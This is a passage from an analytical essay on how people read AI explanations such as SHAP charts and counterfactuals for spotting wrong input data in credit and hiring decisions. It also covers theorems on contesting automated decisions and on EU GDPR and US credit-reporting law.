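| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Graph of the prediction as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model's own equation or tree | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the paper's regression coefficients. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would score 33%, so most of these results are worse than guessing. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for only 1.9 of their eight answers. That works out at about 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it was not, so they were only slightly more likely to choose it when it applied.

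Participants who misread the importance chart in this way were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. Similarly, confidence did not match accuracy in the UK credit experiment.

The test is somewhat harsh, though. Most people know that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, so "true" is a sensible guess about the model and may well be correct. A participant could have answered "true" knowing that the answer came from general knowledge and not from the chart. Xuan and colleagues asked for answers based on the explanation, but not everyone will have taken this literally.

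The study also didn't test whether people notice a missing feature. The researchers removed the number of pregnancies from the data before training the models, but no question let participants say that the models should have used this feature or any other that was absent from the list.

### How people fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning, to find out how such mistakes arise. Participants saw three explanations of why a model had given a score of 31 to someone applying for a higher credit limit: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as one feature changed. For each explanation, they said which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if its value increased,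 and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50.

A SHAP chart shows the answers to only the first two of these questions. All nine participants read those answers correctly, but hardly any said that the chart left the other two unanswered. Four participants used a bar's sign and length to predict what would happen if the feature's value changed. One explained that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

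This is wrong because, in the linear formula, a bar can be negative either when a helpful feature is below average or when a harmful one is above it. Applicant A's bar for debt collections is −10 because her recorded value is too high. By this participant's reasoning, she should take on more debts. The mistake is obvious with debts but harder to spot with a feature such as the number of credit accounts, where a layperson may not know whether a higher or lower number is better.

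The first half of the participant's remark is more worrying for finding input problems. The participant inferred from the bars that the recorded values were low, although the applicant's profile was available to check. A user who infers values from the bars cannot discover that the system recorded a wrong one. If A assumed that a negative bar meant a low number of something good, she might never learn that her file contained a debt.

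Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", meaning that readers need to know something about how the software produced them to recognize which conclusions they don't support. The nine participants lacked this knowledge and made plausible assumptions instead. That is too few people to establish how common each assumption is, but the pattern agrees with the larger study of four explanations.

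### Adding a second explanation

One remedy would be to supply the information that people would otherwise invent. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing each explanation with another that covers what the first leaves out. They measure what explanation Y would add to explanation X by

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

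where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two have in common. The overlap should be small, so that the second explanation is worth reading, but not zero, or people will struggle to connect the two. The formula is more of a guide than a calculation, because the paper suggests several ways to estimate H, such as the length of an explanation or its number of features, without settling on one.

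An attribution doesn't show whether a value is typical, so one of the paper's proposals is to pair it with the feature's distribution across the population. A user could then see that an applicant's seventy years at one address is rare, even though its attribution bar is short.

The proposal came without a user study, and later evidence about it is mixed. The UK credit experiment had already tried a modest version by adding averages to a features-based table, but this did not help people find wrong data more often. In the 2026 interviews, participants saw all three explanations together, including the SHAP chart and counterfactual that the 2025 paper recommends as a pair. Together, the three contained the information needed to answer every question, but many participants kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. One participant wrongly ranked the features by the shape of the curves,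 then took an apparent match with the SHAP chart as proof that the curves could be read that way.

A basic chatbot did no better in the interviews. It answered each question with a suitable explanation, but it didn't tell people why the explanation they had been looking at couldn't answer it. The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, it says why, then supplies one that can.

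The online test had 316 participants, half of whom saw SHAP charts and half the curves. One group had the explanation and a short note about it. A second could question a chatbot that explained the limits but offered no second explanation, and a third had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot, and could choose "cannot tell from this explanation" for any question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for SHAP charts.

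| Type of question | Explanation only | Chatbot explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart contains the answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| The chart does not contain the answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

The Navigator more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised. People also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" every time. The effect was even larger for the curves, where recognition of unanswerable questions rose from 16.4% to 60.6%.

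Some of this improvement may be due to practice. People with the Navigator spent over seven minutes on average questioning it, while the comparison group had no equivalent exercise. The test came straight afterwards, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts. No online group received a second explanation without the account of limits, though such a group would have provided the fairest test of the 2025 proposal.

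The results don't show whether a user trained in this way would notice an omitted fact. The credit data contained 23 features, but the researchers gave the model only the six most informative, and none of the ten questions was about the other 17. Users learned that a SHAP chart can't show them what to change, which is different from learning that the model has no information about their guarantor. A second explanation of the same model wouldn't include the guarantor either. A chatbot might help if its designers gave it a list of the model's inputs and a user thought to ask about the guarantee.

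### A few seconds for each explanation

People may not have the patience to ask a chatbot ten questions outside an experiment. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways to present attributions, assuming that participants would read them.

The analysis covers 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants saw grades, credits, family background and finances and made an initial prediction. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and made a final prediction. Some saw no explanation with the suggestion, while others saw feature importance as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

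In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In the round with texts and bar charts, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

The rest of the data doesn't fit the researchers' first explanation, that participants hadn't taken the task seriously. People who decided within two seconds were right 75% of the time, and those who took more than twenty seconds were right 67% of the time, perhaps because harder cases took longer. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. People could do reasonably well by glancing at the suggestion, and the researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well.

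What people skipped depended on their first choice. When the AI agreed with it, they took about half as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice matched the AI's suggestion, so nobody had much reason to read on.

An applicant who expected a loan and didn't get one has a reason to study the chart. But an input error may also produce the outcome a person expected. Applicant B, who knows about his debt, may see no reason to look further, and neither may a caseworker who agrees with a score. Few people will look for an error that worked in their favour.

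Reading for longer did not reliably improve people's judgement. They took about three times as long with bar charts as with no explanation, and about four times as long with texts. Both formats made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Across all formats, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among those without experience of AI who read the texts, 77% switched when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

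Spillner and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory and describe the differences between these subgroups without testing them. The highlights were also artificial, because the researchers fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and calculated highlights to match, so even a wrong suggestion came with highlights that supported it.

### Bars that contradicted the CV

An explanation should be easier to doubt when the user can see evidence against it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026) with 218 people who rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants could read each applicant's CV and saw a percentage from a system that was supposed to measure suitability. For three applicants, the percentage matched the average rating given by graduate students in occupational psychology. For the other three,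 the researchers set it 40% too low.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart covering work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English. When the percentage was too low, the researchers also moved the bars down. One applicant had an above-average grade and spoke fluent English, but his chart showed the grade as a strong disadvantage and his English as a weaker one. The researchers wanted participants to compare the bars with the CV and realise that the percentage couldn't be right.

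The bars had the opposite effect. When the percentage was too low, people who saw the bars stayed closer to it than people who did not. When it was accurate, the bars made little difference. But the bars made participants feel they understood the system better, with an average rating of 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 without bars.

This set-up is close to an input problem. Hunsicker and colleagues chose the low percentages to imitate faults such as errors in reading data from a CV, or bias in the training data. If software had failed to register an applicant's fluent English, the employer could see the correct level on the CV and an odd negative bar beside the percentage, which ought to be enough to raise suspicion.

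In the UK credit experiment, by contrast, a features-based table slightly improved detection of wrong data, but it also showed the recorded values. The job-applicant charts showed only the direction and size of each influence. A participant who saw a negative bar for fluent English could not tell whether the system had misread the CV or the employer wanted something other than fluency, and may have assumed that the negative influence was justified. The credit participants had also been told to expect errors and could challenge the decision. The job-applicant study measured how far participants' ratings were from the system's percentage, but did not record whether they knew what was wrong.

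The researchers drew the bars by hand, and they were consistently too low. Real attributions for a single misread entry would usually contain one strange bar among several sensible ones. The strange bar might stand out more, or people might overlook it because the others looked right.

### When the ranking looks right

In all these studies, people's own expectations strongly influenced what they did with an explanation. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) treat comparing the AI's output with one's own judgement as a legitimate use of explanations in *EUCA*, a guide to designing them for people without technical knowledge. One of the purposes they studied was resolving a disagreement with the AI, as when an estate agent wants an explanation because the AI's price differs from her own judgement. To develop the guide, they interviewed 32 laypeople, who chose and sorted cards showing twelve forms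 of explanation for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. By contrast, the Colorado child-welfare screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition.

Users can reasonably check a model's logic by comparing its ranking of features with their own judgement. If a lender's chart shows that unpaid debts counted most, the lender is using a sensible rule. But the chart would look just as sensible if the debt belonged to someone else, as it does in A's case. An error can change a number without making the ranking look strange, so an ordinary-looking ranking is weak evidence that the file is correct.

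The following figures are invented to show how little the reader learns. Suppose that 5% of files contain a serious error, and that charts look as expected for 80% of accurate files and 60% of faulty ones. In general,

share of faulty files among expected-looking charts = p × b / [p × b + (1 − p) × a]

where p is the share of all files that are faulty, a the share of accurate files whose charts look as expected, and b the same share for faulty files. This gives 0.03 / 0.79, or about 3.8%. Seeing an expected ranking has lowered the chance of an error only from 5% to 3.8%. A surprising chart is not much more informative, because about 90% of those would still come from accurate files.

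An explanation helps even less when the user's expectation comes from the same file as the model's inputs. Suppose a caseworker reads in the file about a conviction that belongs to someone else. The chart then matches her expectation because both rest on the same mistake. A match is equally likely whether the record is right or wrong, so she can't use it to check the record.

An applicant knows whether she has ever had a debt in collection, which is more useful for spotting an error than knowing how lenders usually decide. If a chart also printed the recorded values, and applicants found everything as they expected in 95% of accurate files but only 10% of faulty ones, then finding nothing wrong would lower the chance of an error from 5% to about 0.6%. The check would help because she would be comparing the entries with facts about her own life, rather than comparing the ranking with her idea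 of a sensible lender.

Even this check covers only the facts on the list. To notice that a guarantee is missing, an applicant would have to go through the facts she knows about her own situation and look for each one in the chart.

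## Contesting a decision that rests on wrong data

An applicant who has found a false entry in her file still has to get the decision changed. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should be enough to change it. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own principles, so a lender that aims to lend to people who will repay should reverse a refusal of someone who would repay. Most earlier researchers studied algorithmic recourse, in which they assume the decision is correct and look for what people could change about themselves. This doesn't help Applicant A, because the debt in her file is one she never had.

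A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the decision maker cares about, such as whether the applicant would repay. The lender can't know this when it decides, so it uses the probability of repayment and chooses a threshold. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from comparing this threshold with the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's true features. A bank's decision to lend to a woman with a high salary and little debt may be epistemically correct even if she then loses her job and defaults.

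A can't prove that she would repay. She has a better chance of showing that the refusal was epistemically incorrect.

### What a surprising explanation proves

Explanations might seem to provide the evidence she needs. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and found a refused applicant whom it would have accepted for a slightly larger loan, 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, although most people would expect a larger request to reduce the chance of approval. (The tree was deliberately overgrown. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while a rule that accepted everyone would have managed 70%.)

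The paper proves that such a clash establishes very little, even when the intuition is sound. Suppose that the true probability of repayment never falls as some feature rises, but LIME gives the feature a negative weight w. Suppose also that LIME varies the features independently and stays within a fixed distance of the case. If

average squared error of LIME's line < variance of (w × feature)

then the model's probability is wrong for at least one set of values within that distance. The reason is that a falling line fits a curve that never falls badly. The best such curve is flat, and even then the error equals the variance on the right. If LIME's line fits the model better than that, the model's predictions must fall somewhere that the true probability does not.

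But the mistake may be in the prediction for someone else, and it may be too small to change any decision. In the paper's counterexample, applicants have one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is above 0.5. The model predicts 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so its predictions rise to 1 at the midpoint and then fall to 0. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME fits the model perfectly and reports a weight of −2, which contradicts the correct intuition that a higher x is better. The model is wrong about this applicant, since it predicts 0.8 instead of 0.6. But both figures are above 0.5, so the lender correctly approves the applicant, and it also decides correctly about everyone within 0.1 of them.

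We can add an applicant at 0.9 to the example. She gets the same weight of −2, but the model predicts 0.2 and the lender wrongly refuses her. We can't tell from the weight alone which of the two decisions to overturn.

Comparing oneself with a similar person has the same weakness. The model refuses an applicant at 0.2 and approves one at 0.26. The refused applicant may fairly object that two applicants this similar should get the same decision, but the correct decision is to refuse both.

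All these errors are in the model. Wrong data need not produce any clash with intuition, and in A's case it doesn't.

### Running the model on corrected values

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: incorrect feature values, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts missing from the model's inputs.

The theorem on incorrect values assumes that the lender's decision rule is epistemically correct. If a person can prove that her true values differ from the recorded ones, and the rule gives a different decision for the true values, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. This follows because the decision for the true values is correct by assumption, and the lender made the opposite decision.

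The loan example is set up so that the rule is right. Changing A's collections from 1 to 0 in a what-if query raises her score from 43 to 63, above the pass mark of 50. If she can prove that the debt isn't hers, the lender should reverse its refusal.

The assumption is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a lender can hardly defend a refusal by questioning the model that produced it. But a query shows only what the model would decide. In the overreliance case from the UK credit experiment, the debt was real and the rule was at fault, so the model would have produced the same bad refusal from correct values.

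Queries also work for B and C, whose wrong values had bars of zero. Entering B's true income or C's true card use reverses the refusal.

The query tool needs to let A change several entries at once, though. Suppose her file listed two false collections, for a score of 23. Removing either one would raise the score only to 43, and she would still fail. Removing both would raise it to 63. If the tool let her change only one entry at a time, she might conclude that neither error mattered.

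An attribution can help her decide what to check first, as the long bar beside the false debt did. But neither an attribution nor a query can prove the true value, because the model will calculate a score for whatever she types. She needs proof from outside the system, such as a letter from the creditor.

### Disagreeing models and facts outside the file

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they fit a model, such as the random seed that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose that 100 such models assess one applicant, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. Only one decision is epistemically correct. If it is refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if it is approval, 70 are. For a model picked at random,

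chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

which here is 30%. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling applicants about such disagreement. It is a good reason for the lender to look again, but it does not mean that a refusal she has already received has a 30% chance of being wrong. The 30% applies before the lender picks a model. If refusal is the correct decision, then a lender that happened to pick one of the 70 has decided correctly.

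This theorem also assumes that the recorded values are true. If 100 good models were all given the false debt in A's record, they might all refuse her, and their agreement would make the refusal look safer than it was.

No query is possible for facts that the model never considered, such as the guarantee from C's sister, because the model has no input to change. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender should consider such facts anyway, because beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They support this with a theorem showing that if two models estimate probabilities perfectly, the one with more features leads to no more normatively incorrect decisions on average than the other.

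As stated, this holds in general only when the threshold is one half. Suppose a lender requires more than a 90% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants look identical, each with a 93% chance. It approves them all, and 14 default. Now suppose new evidence shows that 100 of them are certain to repay and the other 100 have an 86% chance. The lender refuses the second group, 86 of whom would have repaid, so the number of incorrect decisions rises from 14 to 86. The lender is still better off, because a 90% threshold makes sense only if a default costs it about nine times as much as turning away a good customer. The case for considering extra evidence still holds if we weight mistakes by their cost to the lender, but applicants as a group may not benefit.

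### Access, correction and explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people separate rights to see their data and to have a decision explained. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of the data a company holds about them and any available information about where the data came from. Article 16 lets them have errors corrected. If a company makes a significant decision solely by automated means, Article 22 generally gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

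The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarifies how these rights fit together. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached the Court of Justice.

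The judgment of 27 February 2025 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggests that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the answer to a what-if query, but the judgment does not give her the right to choose the values or run the model herself.

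The Court bases the right to check whether the data is correct on the general right of access, not on the right to an explanation. This makes sense because even with a good explanation, an applicant needs to see the recorded values to find a false one.

The Austrian court had asked whether the customer should also be told how each input influenced her rating, which would be a kind of feature attribution. The Court of Justice of the EU did not make this a general requirement. In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how, but press releases are not binding. On 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the judgment to make firms aware of their duties.

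Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly. They argue that the right to an explanation could include what-if access and information about disagreement among models, and that the right to express a view could cover facts missing from the file. The judgment is compatible with this reading but does not establish it.

These rights may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, the proposal would replace a general ban on solely automated decisions with conditional permission. It would also let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests that they claimed were abusive.

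The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). An early draft had dropped the change to automated decisions, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A company could treat an access request as excessive if it could demonstrate an abusive intention, for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). A single request for a credit file after a refusal would not fit that description. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its position, so the member states' agreement has not changed the law.

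### Refusal letters and credit files in the United States

American law comes closer to requiring something like an attribution. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the lender uses a scoring system, the official commentary on the Act's regulations allows it to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

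Comparing B with all applicants gives the linear attribution formula again, so his letter would list his debt but not his filled-in income. Suppose he were instead compared with applicants who only just passed, and they earned £60,000 on average. His recorded £40,000 would put him 10 points behind them. His letter might then list low income as a reason, and he would know at once that this was wrong.

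The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the records themselves. If a refusal is based on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy. She can dispute any entry, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete whatever it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. Applicant A could use this procedure to remove the false debt. It would probably not help applicant B, because American credit reports do not generally list income and his income was lost between two databases.

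Official figures suggest that errors in credit reports are common but that most are not serious enough to change a lending decision. In December 2012, the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on a study of 1,001 consumers who checked their reports from the three national agencies with expert help. Of these consumers, 26% identified at least one potentially material error, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. Credit scores changed for 13% of them, and rose enough to put about 5% in a lower-risk category.

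These figures are old, and they cover all consumers, not just those whom a lender refused. Harmful errors are presumably more common among refused applicants, because such errors make refusal more likely. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of the share of refusals that rest on wrong data, and it matches the share assumed in the calculation on the UK credit experiment only by coincidence.

### Knowing where the data came from

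An applicant who knows where an entry came from knows whom to ask for a correction. If the lender copied a debt from a credit agency, the error may return with the next report even after the lender deletes its copy. But research on data sources has mostly examined how people feel about the sources, not whether knowing the source helps anyone correct a mistake.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts about a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal rentals. The source of the input data, the type of model and whether a human was involved all shaped participants' views of the decision maker. In a follow-up survey, 223 people read about systems that used either public or non-public data. The data source had no significant overall effect on how much integrity they saw in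 the decision maker, though exploratory results suggested that it might matter in combination with the type of model. Nobody in either study had to find or correct a false record.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) deal with contesting more directly in a second paper on the same system, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, also based on 21 interviews. They asked people what they would challenge if the system flagged their home, how they would do it and what information they would need. Participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and act on it. They also wanted to discuss the decision with officials and outside advisers, get support from other people in the same position, and know who was responsible. The case was hypothetical, since the city had not put the system into use, but the answers suggest that many people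 would want someone to talk to as well as a chart or a query tool.

### Gaming and the burden of proof

A lender may object that applicants would use what-if queries to find out which lies would work. An applicant with the same recorded file as A, but whose debt is real, could try different incomes and learn that reporting £64,000 instead of £50,000 would raise her score to exactly 50. This would help her only if the lender accepted the new figure without evidence. Asking for payslips reduces this risk, though some features are harder to document than income.

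Queries can also reveal the model. The invented lender's rule consists of a constant and three weights, so anyone who can see the scores can work out all four numbers with four well-chosen queries. Freiesleben and colleagues propose limiting the number of queries, but a limit high enough for an honest applicant to test her corrections may be too high to protect a model this simple. The lender could slow copying by revealing only the decision and not the score. It could also accept only values for which the applicant has already supplied proof, but she would then have to gather documents before knowing whether the error had made any difference.

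In reply to such objections, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest a decision may be worthless without this kind of access, and that a company that can't provide enough support perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. The Court of Justice has partly resolved the problem of trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. Countries may not bar access to trade secrets as a general rule. This process protects the company's model from competitors, but it's a slow remedy for a refused phone contract. The Austrian customer was still in court more than five years after winning her first ruling.

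A more basic difficulty is that people often struggle to prove the true values, and the theorem on incorrect values applies only if they can. American law shifts part of the burden by requiring agencies to delete what they can't verify. But an agency may verify an entry by asking the company that supplied it, and that company may repeat its mistake, as British Gas did in the case Which? described. In a 2015 follow-up to its study, the Federal Trade Commission contacted 121 consumers whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, though some of them may have been mistaken.

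Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict. For A's false debt, the creditor is the obvious choice. If the debt is real, the creditor should have a contract or an account in her name, whereas A can't document that she never signed a contract.
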